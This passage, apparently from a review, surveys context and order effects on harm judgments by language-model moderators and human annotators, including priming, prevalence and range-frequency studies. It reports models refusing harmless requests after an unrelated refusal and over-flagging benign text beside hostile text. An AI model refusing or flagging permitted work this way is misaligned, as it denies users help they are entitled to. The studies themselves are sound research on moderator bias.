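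However, the models were more lenient when judging lists than when judging each sentence alone. On single sentences from the hate speech collection, Llama flagged 89% of the hateful ones and, by calculation from its precision, about 60% of the harmless ones. When half the sentences were hateful, it flagged 76% of all sentences judged singly, but a share closer to the true 50% in lists. Llama was therefore harsher when a sentence's neighbours were hostile than when they were mostly harmless, but harshest when there were no neighbours. Some of the difference between single sentences and lists may come from the prompts, which had different worked examples for each.

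Longer lists lowered recall, which may explain why GPT-4 labelled fewer posts from the incel forum as violent in larger batches, even though the mix of posts stayed the same. In lists of 1,500 tokens that were a quarter harmful, the models generally caught the most harmful sentences when these were all in the first third and the fewest when they were all in the last third, though Mistral did slightly better with the middle third in two of the collections. The models are therefore more likely to miss a run of threats when it follows a long stretch of harmless text. The harmless text may make the threats look milder, or the models may attend less to the end of a list.

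The lists don't fully separate hostile wording from verdicts. The sentences had no labels, but the model wrote down the number of each sentence it judged harmful as it went. By sentence 40, an accurate model has written about twenty numbers if half the list is harmful, but only about two if 5% is. When Xie and Alanwar edited earlier harm ratings, many later verdicts moved towards the edited ratings, so the growing list of numbers could have caused the assimilation on its own. One test would be to compare how often the models wrongly listed the first sentence in mild and in hostile lists, since they decide on that sentence before writing any numbers.

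### Replies to hostile comments

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested models that gave only one verdict per prompt, so no earlier verdict could influence it. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 980,520 replies from the comment sections of news sites, once alone and once with the parent comment above it. The parent had no label, and the prompt told Haiku to rate only the reply. Yue and Vance compared the results with the votes of human raters, who had seen each comment alone.

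The table shows how many of the replies that the raters considered toxic Haiku flagged.

| | Reply alone | Parent shown |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic parent | 68% | 69% |
| Civil parent | 65% | 73% |

Showing Haiku a toxic parent comment hardly changed its verdicts on toxic replies, while showing it a civil one raised the share it flagged by 8 points. So the toxic parent made a toxic reply look milder only compared with a civil parent. The gap was wider for Qwen2.5 7B, which flagged 17% of toxic replies with a toxic parent and 27% with a civil one.

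Showing Haiku the message each reply answered, whether hostile or not, raised the share of all replies it flagged from 22.4% to 30.9%. An experimenter who compared hostile context only with no context could mistake this increase for an effect of hostility.

Replies to toxic comments may differ from replies to civil ones, so Yue and Vance also compared replies that had received exactly the same votes. They used 38,985 replies with at least 20 raters each. When the models saw the parent comment, Haiku flagged replies to toxic parents 0.92 times as often as replies to civil parents, and Qwen 0.65 times as often. Without the parent comment, the ratios were 1.00 and 0.96. This is fairly strong evidence that unlabelled hostile text can produce contrast.

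People seem to react differently from Haiku. For 9,903 of the replies, Yue and Vance had labels from *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* by raters who saw the parent. These raters were 3.36 times as likely to call a reply toxic if its parent was toxic, while raters who had not seen the parent were 2.48 times as likely. Showing Haiku the parent lowered its ratio from 1.46 to 1.24.

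The raters who saw the parent may have a higher ratio partly because they called only 1.2% of these replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the other raters. Haiku, by contrast, flagged more replies when the prompt included the parent. The ratio tends to be higher when fewer comments count as toxic. In the full set of news comments, it was 1.96 when 30% of the votes were enough to call a comment toxic and 3.72 when it took 80%.

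Even a real contrast effect here might not be spillover, because the parent is relevant context. An angry reply to a racial slur may deserve more leniency than the same words elsewhere. A threat in an unrelated thread would not justify that leniency. Comparing replies with equal votes doesn't solve this problem, because the raters hadn't seen the parent.

Yue and Vance's study is mainly about another complication in real threads, Haiku's tendency to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Haiku flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku can become harsher as a thread goes on even if nothing hostile has been said. When Yue and Vance rewrote these comments in the third person and showed Haiku each one alone, most of the false rise in toxicity with depth disappeared. When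 Haiku also saw the parent comment, rewriting both removed only a quarter of the rise, so Haiku was evidently reacting to more than the pronouns.

Yue and Vance also had Haiku judge turns from conversations between people and chatbots, with the previous turn in view. Human labelers marked a turn unsafe 1.21 times as often after an unsafe turn as after a safe one. The ratio for Haiku's labels was 0.86. The lower ratio could be contrast, but the speakers alternate in these conversations, so a model that mostly flags one side's turns would also produce a ratio below 1.

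### Harmless requests after hostile turns

A direct test would show a model abusive text from elsewhere, with no verdicts attached, and then have it judge an unrelated, harmless item. None of the experiments described here does this, and none has a model rate items after reading a distressing story. The abusive text should not address the grader, because text that does can change the grader's verdicts on other items in the same prompt.

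Developers of guard models, which screen a chatbot's conversations for harm, often want earlier turns to affect the verdict. *TRACE* (2026) adapts Llama Guard 3, which normally scores single messages, to read whole conversations, and prompts it to treat a harmless-looking last message as unsafe if the conversation is moving towards harmful content. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that raises the next turn's risk score after the chatbot gives a partly harmful answer. *HRGuard* (2026) describes a system meant to stop people from using a chatbot to manipulate a partner or a victim. It keeps a cumulative score over the turns of a conversation.

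These designs make sense because an attacker can split a harmful request into several innocent-looking ones, so the earlier turns are evidence about the last one. But they could also penalise someone who was abusive earlier and now wants help with a recipe.

There is little evidence about how often that happens. HRGuard's developers have left broader testing for false alarms on harmless conversations to future work. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports false-alarm rates on about 1,000 conversations filtered for unsafe keywords. One detector wrongly flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of them, depending on its calibration. But the conversations were meant to be harmless throughout, so these rates don't show whether earlier abuse makes false alarms more likely.

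A model can also refuse a harmless task because the text it is asked to work on is hostile. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests to rewrite hateful or offensive text in inoffensive language. The texts that models wrongly refused to rewrite were generally more toxic than the average text in the same collection. This isn't spillover, because the hostile text is part of the task.

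The closest experiment to a direct test is Jordan (2026), *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Jordan asked nine models for mildly contentious opinions, such as which world religion has the least coherent core doctrine. In one condition, the conversation began with a much more extreme request on another topic, which was to rank every institution of some kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed. The models usually declined, at least in part, and then received the milder request. Each model received each of the 60 milder requests ten times per condition.

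An unrelated refusal made Claude Haiku 4.5 and all four OpenAI and Google models less willing to answer, by 11.8 to 30.5 percentage points. It made Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more willing, by 16.8 and 10.7 points. Jordan suggests that after an extreme request, a modest one may look reasonable to the Opus models by contrast.

Another possible explanation for Opus 5's results is that partly complying once made it more inclined to comply again. It fully refused the extreme requests only about 58% of the time, and some of its partial refusals already included much of the ranking.

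Jordan also tested the milder request after a harmless factual question on the same topic. The table gives the percentage of requests that the Claude models answered. The figures for the harmless question come from a separate run, in which the rates for the request alone were within about two percentage points of those in the table.

| Model | Request alone | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal |
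|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 44.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 16.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 13.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Haiku's answer rate fell as sharply after a harmless question as after a refusal, so the drop after a refusal may have nothing to do with the extreme request. Sonnet 5 answered most often when it saw the request alone, less often after a refusal, and least often after a harmless question. The comparison is imperfect because the harmless question was on the same topic as the later request and the extreme request was not. Jordan notes that the experiment lacks a harmless question on a different topic, which would show how much of the effect comes from changing the subject.

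A second set of requests gave clearer signs of assimilation. Jordan took public benchmark prompts that were borderline for a given model, meaning that it sometimes answered and sometimes refused them. In the five models with at least 30 such prompts, an earlier refusal of a different prompt lowered the share answered by about 6 to 28 percentage points. An earlier harmless question raised or lowered it by no more than about 5 points. Each model saw each prompt only once per condition, so the figures for individual models are imprecise. Even so, Opus 5 appears to have become about 17 points stricter on these prompts after an unrelated refusal, although it had become more lenient with the opinion questions.

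These results are only indirect evidence about a moderator that has read twenty threats. The earlier requests were extreme or sensitive but not abusive, and the context still included the model's own refusal, which is a kind of verdict. Jordan also measured whether the models would answer a request, and a model can become less willing to answer without judging the request to be more harmful.

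## Human annotators labelling hate speech in sequence

People also change their standards as they label one hostile comment after another. In the main experiment on hate speech, they became slightly more lenient, which is the opposite of what cumulative assimilation would produce. Nobody has established the cause, and the evidence for this shift is weaker than its significance tests suggest.

### Fifty tweets in a row

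In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels from an experiment that Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Annotation Sensitivity*. In that experiment, 908 people in the United States judged whether 3,000 tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Each person received one batch of 50 tweets. Fifteen people labelled each batch, three in each of five versions of the task.

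In version A, both questions appeared on one screen. Versions B and C put them on consecutive screens, with hate speech first in B and offensive language first in C. In version D, annotators judged all 50 tweets for hate speech, then all 50 again for offensive language. Version E reversed that order. The table gives the share of tweets with each label and the estimated change, in percentage points, between the first tweet and the fiftieth.

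| Version | Hateful (%) | Offensive (%) | Change, hateful | Change, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.8 | 51.6 | −1.9 | −5.9 |
| B | 29.6 | 58.8 | −1.5 | −5.3 |
| C | 28.2 | 58.5 | −3.4 | −6.8 |
| D | 33.5 | 54.4 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| E | 31.8 | 59.0 | −5.8 | −3.2 |

The estimates come from a straight line through the labels,

$$P(\text{label at position } j) = a + bj$$

where $b$ is the change in probability from one tweet to the next. Over all versions, $b$ is −0.00057 for hate speech and −0.00090 for offensive language. The fiftieth tweet is 49 steps after the first, so it is 49 × 0.00057 = 2.8 percentage points less likely to receive the label "hateful" and 49 × 0.00090 = 4.4 points less likely to receive the label "offensive". Beck and colleagues give the second figure as 4.5, which corresponds to 50 steps.

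Both slopes are highly significant in the published analysis, but its standard errors are about what one gets by treating all 44,550 judgments as independent. They are not independent, because all fifteen people saw a given tweet at the same position. If a few more vicious tweets landed near the start of the batches by chance, all fifteen annotators would produce a decline. When $m$ people judge each tweet and any two of their labels have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of about

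$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The agreement between versions suggests a correlation of roughly 0.3 for hate speech and 0.4 for offensive language, which would more than double the standard errors. The decline in "offensive" labels would still be about two standard errors from zero, but the decline in "hateful" labels would not. The ten negative slopes are also not independent confirmations, since every version used the same tweets in the same order.

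### Why fatigue is plausible but unproven

Beck and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom may have caused the decline. Tired people often settle for a good-enough answer, and "no" may be easier when a tweet takes some thought. The order of the questions also could not explain how the slopes differed between versions. Fatigue might account for that, because everyone had the same number of judgments to make.

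Versions D and E allow a rough check for fatigue, because annotators began the second pass after 50 judgments. They called 59.0% of the tweets offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second, which is consistent with fatigue. The hate speech labels fit less well. Their estimated rate was 34% at the start of the first pass and 35% at the start of the second, when the annotators should have been more tired. The change of question may have revived them. They had also read every tweet before, so tiredness was not the only difference between the passes.

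The decline might even be an improvement, because annotators may have learned to apply the definitions more strictly and so counted fewer rude tweets as hate speech. Without agreed correct answers, the data can't show whether later labels were worse or just different.

### What the fixed order hides

To test for assimilation or contrast, an experimenter would show the same tweet to some people after a run of vicious tweets and to others after mild ones. In this experiment, all fifteen annotators saw each tweet after the same predecessors. If few of them called a tweet hateful, it may be mild, or it may have seemed mild after something worse, and we cannot tell which by comparing its labels. Since the order was random, one could still compare different tweets that happened to follow hateful or harmless ones, but that would be a rougher test, and Beck and colleagues do not report one.

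The slopes provide indirect evidence against a gradual build-up of assimilation. The annotators labelled about 28 of the 49 tweets before the last one as offensive. If each offensive tweet had made later ones look a little worse, the share of hateful labels should have risen through the batch, but it did not rise in any version. The slopes don't count against assimilation that reached its full strength after two or three tweets, because that would hardly affect them.

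### Each label and the one before it

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested directly whether a worker's previous label influenced the next one. They predicted each label from the worker's previous label and a reference answer. The reference answer came from experts or, for translations, from the average of at least fifteen workers. The table shows the previous label's coefficient for the more reliable workers.

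| Task | Type of answer | Effect of the previous label |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | yes or no | −0.17 |
| Which of two events came first? | one of two | −0.57 |
| How much emotion does a headline express? | scale | −0.01, not clear |
| How well does a translation keep the meaning? | scale | +0.03 |

The first two coefficients are in log-odds, so the −0.57 for event order would lower a 50% chance of repeating a label to 36%. Gemini's coefficient for research proposals was almost the same. For all workers together, the coefficient for event order is +0.20 in the published table, but the effect is described as negative in the text, so the figure for reliable workers is safer to use.

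Translation ratings showed the opposite effect, called assimilation. A translation that followed a highly rated one received a slightly higher score than it deserved. The type of answer may matter, since people can use their last score on a scale as a starting point for the next, but the tasks also differed in content. The effect on translations shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item task to 0.015 in the last third. Fatigue should make people rely more on the previous score over time, so the decline looks more like people learning to use the scale.

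Averaging scores across workers did not remove the bias. With one worker per translation, the gap in scores between translations that followed a good one and those that followed a bad one was 0.18 standard deviations. With fifteen workers it was still 0.12, because they all read the items in the same order. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend a separate random order for each worker.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires avoid streaks

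Experienced professionals show negative dependence too. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) examined 150,357 decisions by US asylum judges. A judge was 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case than after denying it. The gap was 3.3 points when the analysis excluded judges who almost always decided the same way and compared only consecutive cases of the same type on the same day. After two grants in a row, a judge was 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum than after two denials.

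In an experiment, loan officers in India reviewed real past applications. They were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one when their pay did not depend on accuracy, but the gap almost disappeared when it did. Baseball umpires must call a pitch a strike if it passes through a defined zone, and cameras record where it went. For pitches in the same place, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike straight after calling one. As with language models, borderline items were the most affected. Slides by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) report a gap of 3.5 percentage points for pitches near the edge of the zone and 0.2 for obvious ones.

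The researchers favour the gambler's fallacy as an explanation, the belief that a short random sequence should look balanced. A judge who has just granted asylum twice may expect the next case to be weak before opening the file. A contrast effect would lead to the same decisions, but because the next case looks weak compared with the last one. To separate the two explanations, the researchers checked whether the strength of the previous case still affected the next decision after controlling for how the judge or loan officer had decided the previous one. It did not, which favours the gambler's fallacy, though they could measure strength only imperfectly.

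A human moderator with this habit would be slightly less likely to hide the "genius" remark after hiding a threat. The effect may be small for comments from unrelated threads, because the judges avoided streaks about three times as strongly when consecutive applicants had the same nationality.

### Tiredness, boredom and desensitisation

Streak avoidance depends on the last few decisions. Long exposure could also change a moderator more gradually, through at least three processes that people often treat as one. A tired moderator lacks the energy to decide carefully, and a bored one has stopped paying attention to monotonous work. A desensitised moderator may be alert and attentive but no longer reacts strongly to abuse. The table lists the plausible effects of each process on later harm ratings.

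| Process | Later harm ratings | Role of earlier abuse | After a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | more errors, and a drift towards the easiest answer | none beyond the effort of reading it | recovery |
| Boredom | repeats of the most common label | only through how often each label occurs | recovery, especially after a change of task |
| Desensitisation | lower | essential | lower ratings may persist |

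Boredom could therefore look like assimilation. A bored moderator with a queue full of threats would keep pressing "remove", and might remove the "genius" remark too. In a mostly harmless queue, the same moderator would let a threat through. Tiredness can also push ratings up or down, depending on which answer takes less effort. Only desensitisation predicts that a hundred abusive comments would lower later ratings more than a hundred equally tedious recipes. Every batch in the tweet experiment was a random mixture, so the decline is consistent with boredom, tiredness and desensitisation.

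Boredom is hard to detect from labels alone. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled over 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, which the researchers interpret as labelling on autopilot. But the labels in the final dataset are 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and that mix in random order would give an average run of about 1.6. A modest change in the mix of tweets could therefore explain the growth.

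Agreement between the students also fell, from 0.92 to 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Over the same period, the students had tests and deadlines at their university and increasingly labelled the same tweet on different days. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets with more than a day between the first and last labels. Labelling speed did not predict agreement.

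A person's standard can also jump between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators marked examples as annoying or not. One annotator labelled 5.6% of the examples from recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, completed on a different day, but the rate stayed flat within each batch. Fatigue over a session would have produced a trend within batches and a return to normal after a rest.

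### Professional moderators

Most research on professional moderators concerns their wellbeing. Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, note that many moderators report long-term psychological harm, which researchers struggle to measure. Whether exposure to hostile content also changes what moderators remove is a separate question, because a distressed person may still apply the rules correctly.

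The experiment in *Awe Versus Aww* (Cook, Cai and Wohn, 2022) could have addressed both. In it, 387 people, nearly all with moderation experience, decided which of several hundred mostly hostile posts to remove. The paper reports their stress, fatigue and distress afterwards but not how their decisions changed during the task. Those with more than two years of experience reported more distress than the others (1.85 against 1.63 on a five-point scale), whereas emotional numbing would predict less. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, also found that exposure made them more sensitive and hypervigilant in daily life. If that carried over into their work, they would rate later comments as more harmful. But feelings are only indirect evidence about ratings, and the most distressed moderators may have left the job before anyone could survey them.

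*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on whether moderators are more likely to judge a headline true if they have seen it before. In the first, 199 moderators in India and the Philippines rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After another task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines and 45.3% of the new ones as true, and the effect of repetition was about the same for true and false headlines. In the second, with 239 moderators, asking about accuracy at the first viewing removed the effect for false headlines.

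So even brief exposure can change a professional's judgment, in this case in a way that would let more misinformation through. But the exposure changed judgments of the repeated headlines, not of unrelated ones. A moderator who has seen the same conspiracy theory fifty times might start to believe it without becoming more lenient towards insults.

Working conditions make it harder to isolate the effect of exposure in ordinary moderation records. Moderators interviewed in India routinely had to review about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 15 to 20 seconds, according to the University of Queensland (2025). They commonly chose whichever decision took the least time. If their decisions changed towards the end of a shift, the cause could be pressure to meet their target rather than the abuse they had read.

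### Similar curves in people and models

GPT-4 labelled a smaller share of posts from the incel forum as violent when it received larger batches, and human annotators flagged fewer tweets towards the end of a batch. The human result has more possible causes. A language model doesn't get tired, so apart from random variation, only its context can make it label the same item differently late in a batch than early on. A person's later labels can also depend on tiredness, mood, the wish to finish and whatever happened the day before.

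The remedies therefore differ. An hour's break may restore a tired annotator but doesn't help a model whose conversation stays the same. A fresh context erases a model's exposure, unless the surrounding software saves notes from earlier items and inserts them into the new prompt. Human annotators have no equivalent, because they remember yesterday's threats even when they start today's shift with a new queue.

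Human order effects can still reach a model through its training data. Kern and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the labels from each version of the tweet task, and the classifiers disagreed about new tweets. If annotators grow lenient towards the end of a batch, a model trained on their labels may become slightly more lenient too. That leniency would be part of the model's weights, so it would affect every verdict, even in a fresh context.

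## Experiments on hostile priming and on rare threats

The tweet experiment could not directly show how a run of vicious tweets affects judgments of the next one, but psychologists have varied how much hostile material people see before they judge something ambiguous. In a 1979 experiment, hostile sentences led people to judge an unrelated man as much more hostile, but the effect almost disappeared in two large replications. More recent research found that people count milder cases as threats when real threats become rare. If the reverse also holds, mild cases should look harmless when threats are common.

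### Hostile sentences and an ambiguous man

Srull and Wyer (1979) ran the experiment on people that came closest to the case of the rude comment after twenty threats. Their 96 participants began with what looked like a language task. Each item had four words, such as "hand break his nose", and the participant underlined three that made a sentence, either "break his nose" or "break his hand". The share of sentences that described hostile acts was 80% for some participants and 20% for the others.

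Another researcher, supposedly running a different study, then gave them a description of a day in the life of a man named Donald, whose behaviour was ambiguous. For example, he insisted that a waitress replace all the silverware because it was dirty. Participants rated him from 0 to 10 on a series of traits, and Srull and Wyer averaged six of these ratings, such as "unfriendly" and (reversed) "kind", into a hostility score.

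People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Donald about 3 points more hostile than the others did. They also rated separate ambiguous acts, such as refusing to let a salesperson into the house, about 3 points higher. An effect of that size would move the "genius" remark from 4 to 7, far above the website's threshold. Srull and Wyer reported that they could sometimes still detect such effects after 24 hours.

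The evidence was weak, however. The experiment also varied the number of sentences, the delay and the description of Donald, which left only four people in each combination of conditions. Wyer later acknowledged that the published statistics might contain an error. A similar 1980 study by Srull and Wyer had standard deviations about six times as large.

### Two large replications

McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues repeated the experiment at 26 sites for their *Registered Replication Report* (2018), using a protocol that Wyer had checked. Participants unscrambled 30 sentences, either 24 or 6 of them hostile. They then rated the same kind of man, renamed Ronald to avoid bringing Donald Trump to mind. The main analysis covers the 22 sites with at least 100 usable participants in each condition.

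Wyer had warned that the setting might matter, because participants had worked through a long booklet in a large classroom. *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, 2021) therefore collected new data from 29 laboratories, in quiet rooms except for one online sample. It also compared 24 hostile sentences with none, which should have made an effect easier to find. In the close replication, 2,123 people saw the 2018 materials. In the conceptual replication, 2,579 people saw sentences and descriptions that each laboratory had written and tested for its own participants.

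| Replication | What people rated | People analysed | Effect of hostile sentences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | described man | 5,610 | +0.08 points | 0.004 to 0.16 |
| 2018 | ambiguous acts | 5,610 | −0.08 points | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| 2021, close | described man | 1,402 | $d$ = 0.09 (0.17 points) | −0.04 to 0.22 |
| 2021, conceptual | described man | 1,641 | $d$ = 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.15 |

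The 2021 figures leave out people who skipped parts of the task, failed an attention check or suspected that the sentences had influenced them. This removed more people from the hostile condition than from the neutral one (38% against 30% in the close replication), which could have biased the comparison. But when the researchers kept everyone, $d$ was 0.07 in both replications. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the small effects, because the same participants' answers showed that men were about 8 centimetres taller than women and that people who called reading a hobby had read more books.

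These results rule out anything like a 3-point effect from this procedure. In the 2021 study, both effects were significantly smaller than 0.35, the average effect in a 2004 meta-analysis of earlier priming studies. The results don't rule out a small effect, since the 2018 replication found an effect on ratings of the man of $d$ = 0.06, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.12. If half of all people would normally rate him above some threshold, an effect of 0.12 would raise that share to about 55%. A psychologist would need thousands of participants to detect an effect that small reliably, but it might still be noticeable on a website that moderates millions of borderline comments.

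The ratings of ambiguous acts are the better guide to comment moderation, since a moderator judges single acts rather than a whole person. These ratings moved very slightly the other way, with people at all 26 sites combined rating the acts 0.10 points less hostile after mostly hostile sentences. The interval (−0.19 to −0.001) just excludes zero.

The replications tested a mild kind of exposure. Participants read a couple of dozen three-word phrases and did not have to judge whether any were hostile, whereas a moderator reads real threats and judges each one. McCarthy and colleagues also think hostile words might have a fleeting effect that researchers could detect only by measuring it many times, immediately after each word.

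A brief priming effect in people could last much longer in a language model. The usual explanation of priming is that a word briefly activates related ideas in memory, but in a running conversation the threats stay in the model's prompt word for word. The replications are therefore weak evidence that models are unaffected, though they remove what had looked like the best human evidence for expecting assimilation.

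### When threats become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested whether changing how common a category is also changes people's idea of it. In one study, 48 students judged 800 computer-generated faces, one at a time, as a threat or not a threat. The faces came from a series of 60 that ran from not very threatening to very threatening. For half of the students, 50% of the faces came from the more threatening half of the series throughout. For the others, this share was 50% for the first 200 faces, then fell in steps until it reached 6% at the 351st face, where it stayed.

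In another study, 84 students played members of an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Other people had rated the proposals beforehand as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One unethical proposal had participants lick a frozen piece of human faeces. An ambiguous one had researchers hand out a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. Unethical proposals made up a third of the total at first, but for half of the students their share fell to about 4% by the end.

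When threatening faces became rare, students began to classify faces they had earlier considered harmless as threatening. When unethical proposals became rare, they began to reject ambiguous ones they would have approved at the start. The statistical term for this change was 5.6 standard errors from zero for faces and 5.0 for proposals. Students who saw a constant mix did not change their standards, so the number of judgments alone cannot explain the shift.

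The effect was hard to prevent, at least in a simpler task in which students judged whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. It persisted when Levari and colleagues warned students that blue dots would become rarer, when they told students to be consistent, and when they offered $10 to the five most consistent students.

This is a contrast effect. A human moderator on a forum that has become almost entirely friendly might start hiding sarcastic posts because they are now the worst ones there.

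### Range-frequency theory

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from the 1960s, offers an explanation. It assumes that people do not judge an item by its absolute value. They judge it partly by where it lies between the lowest and highest values around it, and partly by how many other items it exceeds:

$$J = wR + (1-w)F, \qquad R = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Here $x$ is the item's value, $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values in the context, $F$ is the share of the other items that rank below this item, and $w$ is the weight on the range. Suppose $w = 0.5$ and the "genius" remark has a harm of 4. The table shows the remark's rating, $10J$, on a scale from 0 to 10 among three invented sets of ten other comments.

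| Harm of the ten other comments | $R$ | $F$ | Rating of the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread: 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Mostly mild: 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 8, 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Mostly threats: 0, 2, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 |

All three sets have the same range, so only the remark's rank changes. The website hides the remark among mild comments, where it is worse than eight of the ten others, but leaves it up among threats, where it is worse than only two.

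The theory also predicts that a single exceptionally vicious threat could make everything else look milder. If the worst comment in the mostly mild set had a harm of 20 instead of 10, $R$ would fall to 0.2 and the remark's rating would fall from 6 to 5.

Levari tested this part of the theory in 2022. As Albrecht and Spektor (2025) explain in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, he made a category rarer but also extended its range, so that ambiguous items kept the same relative position. The effect shrank or disappeared, as the theory predicts.

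*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* describes two experiments in which range-frequency theory and a rival model from 1984 both predicted the size and timing of the shift in colour judgments. In the rival model, people keep adjusting their threshold. In a separate task, participants rated how similar colours were without naming them, and the mix of colours affected those ratings too. That suggests the context changes how the items look to people, not only which label they choose.

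Language models score passages lower after highly relevant ones, possibly because the earlier passages change the scale they use. Range-frequency theory would make this explanation more precise. It also predicts that the number of severe items and the severity of the worst one should have separate effects.

### Does plentiful hostility make mild items look milder?

If people expand their idea of a threat when threats are rare, they should narrow it when threats are common. Levari and colleagues tested this narrowing only with coloured dots. For some of the 22 students, blue dots made up 6% of the first 200 trials and 50% from the 351st trial onward. These students became less likely to call a dot from the middle of the colour range blue.

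They did not run the same test with faces or research proposals, so the prediction for hostile material is an extrapolation. The increase also stopped at 50%, far below the share of threats in a long run of abuse. The dots differed only in color, while a death threat and a sarcastic question differ in many respects. If a person treats threats and insults as different kinds of content, the threats may not affect how that person judges insults at all.

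Prevalence also affects social judgments unevenly. Albrecht and Spektor discuss research by Devine and colleagues in which young women's judgments of body size changed with the share of thin bodies they saw. In a later study, young men's judgments changed with the share of muscular bodies but not with the share of thin ones. The mix of items therefore cannot be the only influence, and people's existing ideas about a category probably matter too.

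### Feedback can reverse the effect

People who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons show the opposite pattern, becoming less willing to report one when weapons are rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that which pattern appears can depend on whether people learn if they were right.

Their participants judged whether dots were blue or purple. Blue dots made up 50% of the first 200 trials and 10% of the next 400. Without feedback, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue once blue became rare, as Levari and colleagues had found. When they were told after every answer whether it was correct, they called fewer dots blue. In a pilot study, the shift with feedback was about twice as large ($d$ = 1.2) as the opposite shift without it (0.6).

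Lyu and colleagues propose that people without feedback may notice that they keep answering "no" and start to say "yes" more often, while people with feedback notice their mistakes. Suppose someone misjudges 10% of dots of either colour. With 50 blue dots in 100, they miss five blue dots and make five false alarms, but with 10 blue dots they miss one and make nine false alarms. Because most of the mistakes are now false alarms, the person seems to be saying "blue" too often, and so becomes stricter about what counts as blue.

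For a moderator, the same arithmetic works in reverse when threats are common. If 90 of 100 comments are threats, a 10% error rate produces nine misses and one false alarm, so feedback would push the moderator towards flagging more, which would be assimilation. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review some human evidence for this from visual search in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues inserted short blocks with many targets and feedback between long blocks with few targets and no feedback. Participants became more willing to report a target, and this carried over into the blocks where targets were rare.

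Such a shift can be sensible when the answer is uncertain. Suppose some feature is twice as common in hostile comments as in harmless ones. A comment with this feature has an 11% chance of being hostile if 6% of all comments are hostile, a 67% chance if half are, and a 95% chance if 90% are. A baggage screener who can't make out an object should reason this way. This reasoning is harder to justify for the "genius" remark, because every word is visible and the only question is whether the wording breaks a rule.

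In more realistic tasks, the contrast effect without feedback is weak or absent. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports only a slight, non-significant reversal when volunteers judged images of skin lesions without feedback. After a block of rare targets with feedback, the volunteers stayed more cautious in the next block. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes a test in which experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells. Caruso and colleagues report that both groups became more cautious when cancerous cells were rare and they received feedback, but neither changed significantly without it. Experiments with coloured dots may therefore exaggerate how much human standards drift in practice.

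Contrast and assimilation can also occur in the same task. Jones, Love and Maddox had people learn categories from feedback and found that people perceived each item as less like the previous one than it was. The previous correct answer also shifted their responses towards or away from it, depending on how similar the two items were. Yao and colleagues found a similar combination in models that judged refund requests.

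A language model given only its own earlier verdicts is like people who get no feedback. Corrections from a human reviewer would be closer to feedback, as would the correct answers that Temkit put into the conversation histories. But by the formula in Temkit's study, a history of correct rejections made most models more approving, so the human pattern does not simply carry over to models.

### A small recurrent network

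Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a neural network would show the contrast effect that people show with dots. They used a long short-term memory network, an older design that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a summary forward. The network had a single internal unit, and its input was five numbers between 0 and 1. It had to classify the last number as lower or upper, with the boundary at 0.5, and predict the next label. They trained it on 500 examples with an even mix of lower and upper numbers, then on 500 in which 90% of the numbers came from the lower half.

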